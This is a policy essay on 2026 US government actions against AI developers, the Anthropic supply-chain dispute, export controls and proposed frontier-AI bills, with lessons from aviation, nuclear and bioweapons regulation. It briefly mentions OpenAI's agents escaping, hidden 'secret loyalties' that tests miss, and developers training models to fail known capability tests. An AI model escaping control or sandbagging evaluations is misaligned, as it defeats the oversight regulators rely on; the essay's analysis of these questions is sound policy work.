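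Anthropic cannot change or switch off a model that the military has already installed. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the government eventually abandoned its claim that Anthropic could. But the military will soon want newer models, and Anthropic decides in training which requests each one will refuse. Judge Gregory Katsas made this point at a hearing in May, when he said that AI three months later would be "totally different", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

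Civilian officials had already met such refusals, which military commanders would be less willing to tolerate. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's requests until Anthropic fixed the problem.

The Pentagon also had a democratic argument, that voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports Trump's policies, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026), he objects to a supplier keeping control over lawful military uses of a product the military depends on.

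These are good reasons to buy AI from another company, but much weaker reasons for Hegseth's ban on contractors' unrelated dealings with Anthropic. The Pentagon tests each new Claude model before using it, and did not explain in its official record why testing would miss a harmful change. Tests can miss a flaw that a developer has deliberately hidden, as in Forethought's scenario of secret loyalties, but that is a reason to distrust every AI supplier, not only Anthropic.

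The dispute also bears on the fear of tyranny, because Anthropic was refusing to help with two things a tyrant would want. Its refusal was a check on the government, much like a soldier's refusal to fire. But it was a weak check. Hegseth told Anthropic's representatives that he had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns.

### Two courts and two laws

Hegseth had applied the label under two laws, and Anthropic challenged them in separate courts. It won in California and lost in Washington.

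| | District court in California, August 27 | Appeals court in Washington, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A military procurement law that Congress passed after attacks on Pentagon networks raised concern in 2010 | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Risk it covers | An "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system | "Any person" may "manipulate" a product so that it does not work |
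| Why the Pentagon acted, according to the court | To punish Anthropic for its public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Result | The Pentagon may not use this law against Anthropic | The Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' military work |

In California, Judge Rita Lin noted that the government now conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI. The government still claimed that officials could not trust Anthropic. Michael's memo said the risk had grown partly because the company had become "increasingly hostile" through the press. Lin ruled that the government had punished Anthropic for protected speech and had not given it a fair hearing first. She also doubted that officials feared sabotage, since by April they were discussing how to work with Anthropic on Mythos.

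Lin's ruling also blocked the president's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, according to Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). MeriTalk reported that the ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier by lawful means.

The appeals court considered the broader 2018 law. Katsas, writing for the majority, accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but held that the law depends on what a supplier does, not why. He took seriously the risk that an overly restricted model might shut down and cause a military operation to fail. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She argued that "manipulate" should mean something deceptive, because it appears in the law beside words such as "sabotage", and that Anthropic had stated its limits openly. She warned that the Pentagon's next AI supplier would have to accept its demands or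 risk the same label.

The two rulings conflict less than they seem to. The appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law, and its decision does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the federal government, according to myMotherLode's *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. But the judges disagreed about motive. Hegseth told Anthropic that it could avoid the label by accepting the contract term, which supports the appeals court's view. Michael's memo supports Lin's view because it cites Anthropic's public statements as a reason to treat the company as a risk.

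The majority's interpretation could apply to every leading AI developer, not just Anthropic. They all train their models to refuse some requests, so a future defence secretary could say that any of them might "manipulate" its product.

The case is still open. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear it, and the government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

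### The June 2 order

While the Pentagon was fighting Anthropic in court, other officials were worried about the hacking abilities of Mythos Preview, which the company had revealed in April. Trump planned to sign an order on AI and cybersecurity on May 21 but postponed it, reportedly after calls from Sacks and other technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). The draft would have given the government access to new models for up to 90 days. The version he signed on June 2 cut this to 30 (Tech Policy Press, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*).

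The order describes a voluntary process. A developer approaches the government, and the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests to decide whether the model's hacking abilities make it a "covered frontier model". If so, the developer gives the government access 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. Just Security points out that the order does not define a trusted partner or specify when anyone else may use the model. The public might therefore have to wait much longer than 30 days, although people often describe the process as a 30-day review before public release.

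The order also states that it does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This was partly a legal necessity, because the order relied on no statute, and Just Security argues that courts would quickly have blocked a compulsory scheme without one. Even so, Ropes & Gray's *Trump’s AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls the order the administration's first direct involvement in evaluating frontier models before release. *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (Rubin, Gass and colleagues, 2026) reports that agencies had until August 1 to work out the details.

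### Nineteen days without Fable and Mythos

Ten days after the order disclaimed licensing, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline. According to Transformer, an official told Axios that the administration had first tried and failed to persuade Anthropic to pause the release. Amazon had apparently reported that someone had got past Fable's safeguards. The official said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its national security systems, perhaps within a few weeks.

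This is a better reason than a general fear of powerful AI. If attackers can use a public model to find holes in government networks, defenders with a few weeks' head start can repair those holes first, which makes the model much less dangerous. A department that knew about the holes could hardly wait a year for Congress to pass a law. The controls ended on July 1, after 19 days, which is consistent with the official's estimate.

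The legal method was harder to defend, because export controls are meant to keep technology from foreigners and this order also took the models away from Americans. Transformer argues that officials knew this would happen and wanted it. The Washington Examiner's *How Anthropic lost a battle but could win the war* calls the action "rushed, opaque, and legally dubious". It also suggests that the order might lead to the official approval system Anthropic had wanted, since the industry would now prefer a predictable legal process.

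### OpenAI waits for permission

OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 on June 26, while Anthropic's models were still offline. OpenAI had planned to let everyone use the model, but at the government's request it began with a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Altman called this "bad news" and said OpenAI was working with the government to make the model generally available as fast as possible. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI to launch the model broadly.

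No law required OpenAI to wait. But the Center for American Progress argues that the company had seen what happened to Anthropic, and that a request from a government that has just punished a rival is not really voluntary. In its view, the government's steps together amounted to a licensing system, though no single step created one. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) made the more practical complaint that nobody, apparently including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get approval.

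"De facto licensing" fairly describes what happened in June and July. Anthropic lost its models after declining to pause, and OpenAI delayed its launch until officials were satisfied. It is harder to tell whether the term still applies, because the administration reportedly completed its voluntary framework in early August but declined to publish it. The Information reported in November that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework. A company that is not in touch with the White House therefore has no way to find out what the government expects, and the public cannot check whether officials expect the same from every company.

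### The White House Accord

In September the administration turned towards self-regulation. On September 29 the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) says that they agreed to four layers of checks:

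- Controls that monitor models during training and use, and stop them from hacking or gaining access to systems they should not enter.
- An internal team that makes sure these controls work.
- An independent outside audit.
- A review by the company's board.

Trump called the commitments "morally binding" and praised the companies for policing themselves, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. The accord also commits the companies to meet regularly and set safety standards and best practices together. Their promises seem to have no legal force, as El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* notes. The Super Intelligence Force, a task force Trump announced on October 4, has 120 days to report on the risks of AI and of too much regulation. Its charter also proposes that it consider whether to legally require companies to report security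 breaches to the government, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Emil Michael is a vice-chair and Hegseth is a member, so two of the officials who acted against Anthropic will now advise on rules for the whole industry.

### Retaliation or caution

Critics of state control can point to these events as proof that officials will use safety powers as political weapons. EFF, a digital rights group, calls the export controls an escalation of the administration's "war on Anthropic". The Center for American Progress fears that a president could go further by secretly giving his own party early access to a new model before an election and denying it to the other party, or by holding back a model to help a rival company in which his family had invested. Nobody has shown that either has happened.

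The best evidence of political punishment comes from the Pentagon dispute. Lin found that officials had punished Anthropic for what it said in public, and trade associations told her court that their members feared similar treatment. The law in that case dealt with military suppliers, not the safety of AI for the public, but anyone who expects a licensing office to be apolitical still has to explain why its officials would behave better.

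The evidence about the June restrictions is more mixed. If officials had only wanted to hurt Anthropic, they would have had no reason to delay GPT-5.6. OpenAI was on much better terms with the Pentagon and had signed its own agreement to provide AI for classified systems. The government did treat OpenAI more gently, with a request before the launch instead of an order after it. But Anthropic had reportedly turned down such a request, which could explain the difference. The quick end to both restrictions also suggests caution more than revenge. Even the Center for American Progress concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

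Fear of retaliation can affect a company's decisions even if officials don't intend it to. OpenAI may have agreed to delay GPT-5.6 because it thought the danger was real, because it feared losing the model altogether, or both. After publicly punishing one company, a government may get others to do what it wants without issuing an order that a court could review.

### Whether a clearer law would have helped

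Supporters of regulation answer that officials improvised because they had no law designed for dangerous AI models. Officials used one law about sabotage by suppliers, another about exports, and an executive order that disclaimed the power they later used. These supporters think Congress should replace improvisation with clear rules.

The two court rulings suggest that the wording of a law can limit what officials may do. Both cases involved the same company, officials and memo, but the government lost under a law about sabotage by an adversary and won under a broader one about manipulation by any person. Different judges also heard the cases, though, and Henderson thought Anthropic should have won even under the broader law.

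Clear wording also did not stop officials from acting before they had met a law's requirements. The narrower law required Hegseth to consult other officials, find in writing that no milder measure was reasonably available, and notify Congress. He announced the label on social media before starting that process, and the record did not show which milder measures he had considered. Lin suspended the ban on March 26 but did not issue her final ruling until six months after Hegseth's announcement.

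Courts may be too slow to protect companies from restrictions on AI models, because the restrictions can have their full effect within a few weeks. Lin's suspension came 17 days after Anthropic sued. If Anthropic had challenged the export controls on the day they took effect and a court had moved equally fast, the company would have got its models back only two days earlier than it did. Judges can also be reluctant to intervene during a war. In April the appeals court refused to suspend the supply-chain label while it considered the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the court gave more weight to the military's needs in an active conflict than to one company's financial losses.

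### The missing measurement

The government has not published any measure of whether the restrictions made anyone safer. Its tests of hacking ability are classified, and it has not said how many weaknesses agencies fixed while Fable and Mythos were offline. Without such figures, the public cannot tell whether the 19-day delay achieved enough to justify the disruption, or achieved anything at all.

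How much the order protected depends heavily on what attackers could do with other models. Suppose agencies repaired 30 serious flaws a day, or 570 over the 19 days. If attackers could have found 80% of them with rival models that were still on sale, the order protected against attacks on only the other 114. If they could have found only 20%, it protected against attacks on 456. These numbers are invented, but the NSA could test what share of the flaws rival models can find.

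Whatever benefit the order had, it also took Mythos 5 away from its approved users, some of whom may have been using it to find and fix flaws in their own software. Anthropic said that rival public models could find the same weaknesses, which would mean that the order did little good. The officials who imposed it evidently disagreed, but they have not released the test results that might show who was right.

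## The record of regulating aircraft, nuclear power and biological weapons

Secrecy makes it hard to judge what the 2026 restrictions achieved, but there are decades of public evidence about older technologies. Some of the best comes from aviation, because crashes are hard to hide. This evidence can help test the claims that regulators prevent disasters and that states are the greater danger.

### How flying became safe

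Commercial planes had 51 fatal accidents in 1929, roughly one for every million miles flown, according to Downer (2017) in *Book Review*. Arnold Barnett of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology has measured the improvement since then by calculating a passenger's chance of dying per boarding. MIT News' *Study* gives his worldwide figures.

| Period | Boardings for each passenger death |
|---|---|
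| 1968–1977 | 350,000 |
| 1978–1987 | 750,000 |
| 1988–1997 | 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million |
| 2008–2017 | 7.9 million |
| 2018–2022 | 13.7 million |

The risk has roughly halved every decade. According to more recent figures from IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, fatal accidents fell from one per 3.5 million flights in 2012–2016 to one per 5.6 million in 2021–2025.

Regulators contributed to air safety in two main ways. Before an airline can fly a new type of plane, the manufacturer has to show that the design meets detailed safety standards, and the regulator can refuse to certify it. After a crash, investigators look for the cause. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board does this. It is separate from the FAA, which writes the rules, so it can criticise those rules without judging its own work. After an airliner and a small plane collided over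 Cerritos, California, in 1986, killing 82 people, Congress required airliners to carry equipment that warns pilots of approaching aircraft.

Investigators also learn from near misses. Since 1976 American pilots have been able to report their own mistakes to the space agency NASA, and the FAA usually waives the penalty if the mistake was unintentional. Hanson's plan for AI, by contrast, would make companies pay heavily for near misses. Heavy penalties encourage people to be careful, but also to keep quiet about their mistakes. Regulators can be lenient with pilots partly because a pilot who makes a fatal mistake usually dies too, whereas the head of an AI company may not suffer from its mistakes.

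Barnett credits better technology and training as well as the regulators. Airlines around the world buy many of the same planes, yet the death rate in the least safe group of countries was 36.5 times that in the safest group, so technology cannot be the whole explanation. But the safest countries tend to be richer, and can spend more on airports, maintenance and training.

IATA's figures leave it unclear how much investigating accidents improves safety. African states completed only 19% of the accident reports that international rules required, and their airlines had the world's highest accident rate. But a group of former Soviet republics completed the largest share, 81%, and had an accident rate about twice the world average. Airlines that had passed IATA's own safety audit had 0.98 accidents per million flights, compared with 2.55 for the rest. This is some evidence for private oversight,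 though careful airlines may be more likely to sign up for an audit.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA authorises some of a manufacturer's employees to check a new plane's compliance on its behalf. By 2016 it had delegated 87% of the certification work on the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing, according to Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*. The delegated work included plans that covered MCAS, new flight-control software.

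The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which made it unstable in some conditions. MCAS compensated by pushing the nose down automatically, and it relied on a single sensor. House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes how information about the software failed to reach the people who needed it:

- In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly in a simulator, and called the result catastrophic. Federal guidelines assume that pilots will respond within four seconds. Four of the employees acting for the FAA knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that any of them told the agency.
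- In 2013 Boeing staff planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might mean more certification work and pilot training. An employee acting for the FAA agreed.
- In March 2016 Boeing gave MCAS more power at low speeds. Hours later it asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The officials who agreed did not know about the redesign.

In October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia. A third pilot, who happened to be in the cockpit, told the crew which switches to turn off, and they landed safely. But the captain did not mention the switches in the maintenance log. The next day the same plane crashed with a different crew, killing all 189 people on board. That December an FAA analysis estimated that without a fix the MAX fleet might have about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency let the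 planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed and killed 157 people.

The House report, written by the committee's Democratic staff, blamed regulatory capture as well as Boeing. FAA managers had sided with Boeing against their own experts, and in a 2016 survey of Boeing employees who acted for the FAA, 39% of respondents said they felt "undue pressure". Two Republican leaders of the committee stressed in a statement published by AJOT that the FAA had followed its process. The Transportation Department's Office of Inspector General agreed, but found that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. It also found that the arrangement did not give the Boeing employees acting for the FAA enough independence.

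This is a warning for any plan that relies on AI companies to test their own models, but delegation does not always lead to disaster. The FAA already relied on delegation during the two decades before 2018, and over that period the US death rate per passenger fell by 95%, according to FAA figures quoted by the Senate Commerce Committee.

The case also counts against relying on competition and liability alone. Boeing had a strong commercial reason to avoid the crashes, which cost it more than $20 billion, but it was also hurrying to compete with a new Airbus plane. Rivalry between governments worked better, because China, the European Union and Canada all acted against the MAX before the FAA grounded it. A single world regulator would not have had that check.

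Congress tightened the certification law in December 2020. That month, a Senate Commerce Committee staff report said that Boeing had improperly influenced the FAA's tests of pilots' reactions while the agency was deciding whether the MAX could fly again. The DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024) found that the agency's oversight of Boeing's factories was still ineffective.

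### Nuclear power and the cost of delay

Anthropic's safety roadmap, quoted by the Dwarkesh Podcast, suggests that rules for the most advanced AI may need to resemble those for nuclear energy or finance. An American company needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to build and run a reactor. The worst accident at a licensed American power reactor happened at Three Mile Island in 1979. Part of the core melted, but the commission says the small release of radiation had no detectable effect on anyone's health.

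The 1986 explosion at Chernobyl was far worse. The Soviet state had designed, owned and inspected the reactor. About 30 workers and firefighters died within months, and a 2005 report by United Nations agencies and the affected countries estimated that radiation might eventually kill up to 4,000 of the most exposed people. Soviet specialists had seen signs of the design's weaknesses in a 1975 accident near Leningrad, but they did not tell Chernobyl's operators what they had learned.

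The Fukushima nuclear plant was licensed, but reactors there still melted down in 2011 after an earthquake and tsunami. A commission appointed by Japan's parliament blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the company that ran the plant. The three accidents suggest that having independent inspectors matters more than requiring a licence.

Critics of licensing reply that people should compare reactors with the power stations they replace. In *The Lancet* in 2007, Anil Markandya and Paul Wilkinson estimated that coal power in Europe killed about 25 people per terawatt-hour of electricity, almost all through air pollution, while nuclear power killed fewer than 0.1. A large reactor produces about 8 terawatt-hours a year, so generating that electricity from coal instead would kill nearly 200 more people a year. On these figures, delaying 21 such reactors by one year would cause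 about as many deaths as the United Nations estimated for Chernobyl.

This is a powerful argument against needless delay, but it does not show that looser rules would have saved lives. Reactors may have caused so few deaths partly because the rules were strict. Licensing was also only one cause of delay. The commission opened in 1975, and the first American reactor to go from application to operation entirely under it was at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. The licence took about four years, from 2008 to 2012, and construction took another 11. Utilities had largely stopped ordering reactors decades earlier, partly because demand for electricity grew more slowly than they had expected.

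A licensing agency can also cause delay by applying the wrong test. Hassett's idea of vetting AI models like drugs has a precedent in the Food and Drug Administration's decision to regulate genetically engineered animals as if the change to their DNA were a drug. Cohrssen and Miller (2017), in *How the FDA Virtually Destroyed an Entire Sector of Biotechnology*, say that the agency spent about two decades reviewing a salmon that merely grew faster, and five years approving one small trial of a mosquito designed to have offspring that die young. Under drug law, the agency would eventually have had to find that the lethal gene was safe for the mosquito. Cohrssen and Miller firmly oppose the policy, but this absurd requirement shows how badly an existing law can fit a new technology.

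The case for speed is weaker for AI than for reactors or salmon. Delaying a medical model may lead to deaths, as delaying a reactor does, but nobody can calculate how many deaths a frontier model would prevent or cause, whereas Markandya and Wilkinson could do so for coal.

### A treaty and a secret weapons programme

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972. The treaty bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling germs as weapons, but it set up no inspections. Over the next few years the Soviet government secretly expanded its biological weapons programme. It put much of the work in Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that claimed to make medicines and vaccines.

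Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy chief, moved to the United States in 1992 and described the programme in his book *Biohazard* (1999). He estimated that about 60,000 people had worked on it. A factory in Kazakhstan was built to produce 300 tonnes of anthrax within a year if war came. The programme also turned smallpox into a weapon, although the Soviet Union had proposed the worldwide campaign that eradicated the disease and had donated more than a billion doses of vaccine.

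On April 2, 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk. Alibek heard that workers had removed a clogged air filter and the next shift had started the machinery without replacing it. Officials blamed the resulting deaths on contaminated meat. Matthew Meselson and colleagues investigated after the Soviet Union collapsed and reported in *Science* in 1994 that at least 66 people had died. Most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory, and livestock had died as far as 50 kilometres away. The researchers estimated that less than a gram of spores had escaped.

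The Biological Weapons Convention may have restrained other governments, but it did little to stop the Soviet Union, which lied about its compliance. Western officials learned the scale of the Soviet programme mainly from Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist who defected in 1989. A treaty to limit AI would face the same difficulty, though chip factories and large data centres are easier to find than a laboratory disguised as a vaccine maker.

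Private groups have had much less success making biological weapons. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, but the anthrax it sprayed over part of Tokyo in 1993 was a harmless strain and killed nobody. Letters containing anthrax killed five Americans in 2001, and the FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at a US Army laboratory.

So the record supports people who see states as the greater danger, at least with biological weapons. But states had the advantage because these weapons were difficult to make. If AI models can guide an amateur through the work, the next group like Aum Shinrikyo may succeed, which is why Amodei wants to test models for this ability.

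### A legal power stretched in secret

After September 11, 2001, the NSA collected phone records in bulk. The records showed who called whom, when and for how long, but not what they said. From 2006 the agency relied on a law about records "relevant" to a terrorism investigation, and the secret court that approved the collection heard only the government's side.

The public learned how officials were using the law when Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked one of the court's orders in June 2013. In January 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, reported that it had found no case in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a terrorism investigation. A federal appeals court ruled in May 2015 that the law had never authorised the programme, and Congress ended it that year.

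Officials had stretched the meaning of one ordinary word to cover almost every phone call in the country, and correcting this took nine years. Even a well-drafted law would not have helped much while its interpretation stayed secret. This matters for AI because the NSA now runs the classified tests that determine which models fall under the June 2026 order. The correction still came, and without violence, because a journalist could publish the leak and judges could overrule the government.

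### Stigler's theory and its critics

The economist George Stigler gave the classic account of capture in "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971), arguing that industries usually get the regulation they want. Suppose a rule raises prices by $5 a year for each of 100 million customers and splits the money equally among ten firms. Each firm gains $50 million a year and will lobby hard to keep the rule, while no customer will spend a day fighting over $5. Stigler thought firms particularly wanted rules that kept out new competitors.

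The Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled American airline fares and routes from 1938, fitted the theory well. For the next 40 years it let no new airline join the major carriers. Congress opened the industry to competition in 1978 but left the FAA in charge of safety, and flying continued to get safer. A government can therefore abolish a regulator that protects an industry from competition without giving up safety regulation.

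Later scholars qualified Stigler's theory. Sam Peltzman argued in 1976 that politicians also need consumers' votes, so an industry seldom gets everything it wants. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), treated capture as a matter of degree. Carpenter added that firms may use their influence to weaken rules instead of making them stricter. Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, combine these ideas by defining capture as industry influence that causes a policy to harm the public interest, so a company's support for a good law does not count.

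R Street describes how sincere campaigners can help an industry without meaning to. The economist Bruce Yandle's example was a ban on Sunday alcohol sales, which pleased both Baptists, who disapproved of drinking, and bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally. Safety campaigners may similarly persuade lawmakers that AI needs strict rules, which large companies may then shape to burden their rivals.

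Groups other than AI companies might also capture a regulator. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that AI threatens the income of lawyers, teachers, health workers and many others, any of whom might press a central regulator for protection. In the same magazine issue as Cohrssen and Miller, the economist Pierre Lemieux imagined a government that required a licence to own a robot, supposedly to protect workers, and so created a class of people without robots. He considered state control of new technology the most serious danger.

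### How AI companies influence policy

Wei and his colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024, and did not contact anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose models. They asked which methods companies were using to influence American policy:

| Method | Interviews that identified it, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda, for example by stressing the race with China | 15 |
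| Lobbying and other direct advocacy | 13 |
| Funding or otherwise influencing academics | 10 |
| Controlling what information officials receive | 9 |
| Using the prestige of executives and engineers | 7 |
| Influencing the media | 7 |

Most of the experts did not think companies had already captured American AI policy. A majority worried that industry influence would lead to weak rules or none, while only three interviews covered companies using policy to hurt competitors. One economist said that regulatory barriers hardly mattered when a training run cost a billion dollars. These are a few people's opinions from before the United States had much AI law, but they suggest that capture can also lead to too little regulation.

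Wei and colleagues cite a count in which the number of lobbyists working on AI in Washington rose by 120% in 2023, and industry had hired 85% of them. In Europe, Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs, joined the AI company Mistral and lobbied for an exemption from the EU's AI Act that would have helped the company.

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) looked for newer evidence in 100 news articles. They found 249 examples of 27 methods that companies or governments use to weaken oversight. The most common arguments for weakening it were that regulation stifles innovation, is red tape, and harms the national interest. The count covers only what journalists reported and doesn't measure how often companies succeeded. Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure the extent of capture. Some of the methods, such as disputed readings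 of copyright law, would fall outside Wei's narrower definition unless they changed policy.

Birhane and colleagues report that the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's Greg Brockman and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg have backed tens of millions of dollars in political spending in favour of "industry-friendly policies". In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards. The industry is therefore divided, and a regulator might face pressure in both directions.

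The clearest sign of influence in 2026 is that the president weakened the June executive order after technology leaders reportedly called him. That fits the experts' fear of weak rules better than it fits Stigler's theory. The change does not prove capture, because the shorter period of early access may be enough and officials may have had their own reasons for it.

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) explains that the problem may persist because AI changes quickly, a few companies have most of the money, and officials who do not understand the technology have to ask those companies about it. The FAA had the same difficulty with MCAS, even after decades of certifying planes.

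### What crashes cannot teach

In *Rational Accidents*, Downer argues that tests and models cannot by themselves prove that a complex machine is almost perfectly reliable, because errors can escape even the most careful assessment. Testing alone would also take too long. Under FAA guidance, a catastrophic failure is acceptable only if it is expected less than about once in a billion flight hours. To be 95% sure of this from testing alone, engineers would need about 3 billion hours without such a failure, which would take a hundred planes flying day and night more than 3,400 years.

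Manufacturers rely on experience to fill the gap. Each new airliner closely resembles older ones, and airlines now make nearly 40 million flights a year, so weaknesses show up. Downer has also questioned whether nuclear engineers can copy aviation's success. The world has fewer than 500 working power reactors, of many different designs, so engineers have much less experience to learn from.

AI models have many users, so their common faults show up quickly. But developers replace the models every few months, and experience with one may be of little help in predicting how a more capable successor will behave when it has a chance to escape human control.

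The aviation industry could also survive its mistakes and learn from them. Its deadliest accident, a collision between two airliners on a runway in Tenerife in 1977, killed 583 people, and airlines changed how crews communicate as a result. However, the FAA knew about the flaw in the MAX after the first crash but grounded the planes only after the second. People may learn some of the same lessons with less harm from near misses, such as the escape of OpenAI's agents, if companies report them and the next failure is similar.

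If an AI catastrophe killed everyone, nobody would be left to investigate it. A permanent tyranny would leave survivors, but unlike Americans when they learned about the phone records, they would have no free press to publish a leak and no court able to overrule the government.

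## Whether rules can restrain AI without giving governments control of it

When the Pentagon tried to punish Anthropic in early 2026, many people who had long called for AI regulation took the company's side. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote on Twitter that everyone who had favoured government control of AI now opposed it. Wiblin (2026), who had spent years asking for more public oversight of AI companies, replied that Andreessen had reduced a complicated question to a choice between more government and less. The important question is how a government intervenes, on what terms and for what purpose. Someone can support a law that lets a fire chief close streets for public safety and still object if the chief closes them at random and demands bribes from anyone who wants to pass.

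This answers the charge of hypocrisy, but whoever wrote the fire chief's law gave the same power to every later chief, including the corrupt one. Patel, who also took Anthropic's side, wrote in his Dwarkesh Podcast essay that he knew of no way to design an AI regulator that would not tempt a despot. No law could protect against every despot, since a hostile president can already hurt an AI company in many ways. Patel lists permits for the power stations that data centres need, antitrust cases, and pressure on the big technology companies that supply Anthropic with chips and money. A fairer test is whether a law would give such a president more power over AI than he already has.

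### Two bills before Congress

Members of the House introduced two bills on July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped. Each bill would let a cabinet secretary stop a model, but the two have very different safeguards.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), sponsored mainly by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would let the secretary of commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model, but only after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". The House's *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), from Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, would require large AI companies to be able to shut down their models. After certain incidents, the secretary of homeland security could order them to do so. The company would carry out the order, so officials would not have a switch of their own, as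 Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains.

Both bills went to committee. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in mid-September that the FRONTIER Act was still in committee. Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought a combined AI package might be ready for a floor vote in December. OpenAI has endorsed independent audits like those in the bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

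### A closed list of dangers

A law can specify which dangers justify blocking a model. An official who wants to block a model for some other reason then has to argue that it poses one of those dangers, and a judge can rule that it does not. The FRONTIER Act takes most of its list from California's SB 53, and both cover only risks of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in property damage.

One loosely worded item can defeat the purpose of the rest. In the AI Kill Switch Act, loss of control includes a model acting against its developer's or operator's instructions in a "high-stakes context", however little harm results. If an army's model refused an order to fire on a crowd, a government lawyer could call that a loss of control and have the company restrict the model or shut it down. This is very close to the abuse that Patel expected from the phrase "autonomy risk". Congress could prevent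 it by stating that refusing an unlawful order is not a loss of control. The FRONTIER Act is safer on this point because an escape counts only if it could contribute to deaths or damage on the scale above.

A list can also cover too little. The FRONTIER Act applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and officials could raise that threshold but not lower it, which stops a future administration from extending its power to small developers. But Kaplan's figures from December 2026 indicate that most of the Claude models released that year were trained with less computation, so the secretary could not use the emergency power against them, however dangerous they were.

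A list also protects nobody if officials can use another law instead, as they used export controls in June. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says that the bill's emergency power would be the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. This may be the bill's best protection against political abuse, because it would take away a power that officials have already used. But Lutnick's letter in June emphasised the danger that foreign military intelligence would get hold of the models, and a future secretary might argue that this is a different ground, which the provision does not cover.

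### Tests that companies can run themselves

If the government publishes its tests and the score it considers dangerous, a company can find out before release whether its model will pass, and a court can check whether officials treated two companies alike. Neither was possible in June 2026. That month, Dean Ball complained in *What Should Be Done*, an essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, that officials without a standard would refuse every request to release a powerful model. This was too pessimistic, since the administration cleared GPT-5.6 less than two weeks after its limited launch. But the administration has not published the standard it applied.

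Published tests are easier to cheat, because a developer could train a model to fail known questions about viruses while leaving most of its knowledge intact. A detailed test on biological weapons might also teach people something dangerous. The government could reduce both problems by publishing only the method and the pass mark. A judge could still see the questions. Tests also go out of date, and Ball thought a standard written in June might be irrelevant by September.

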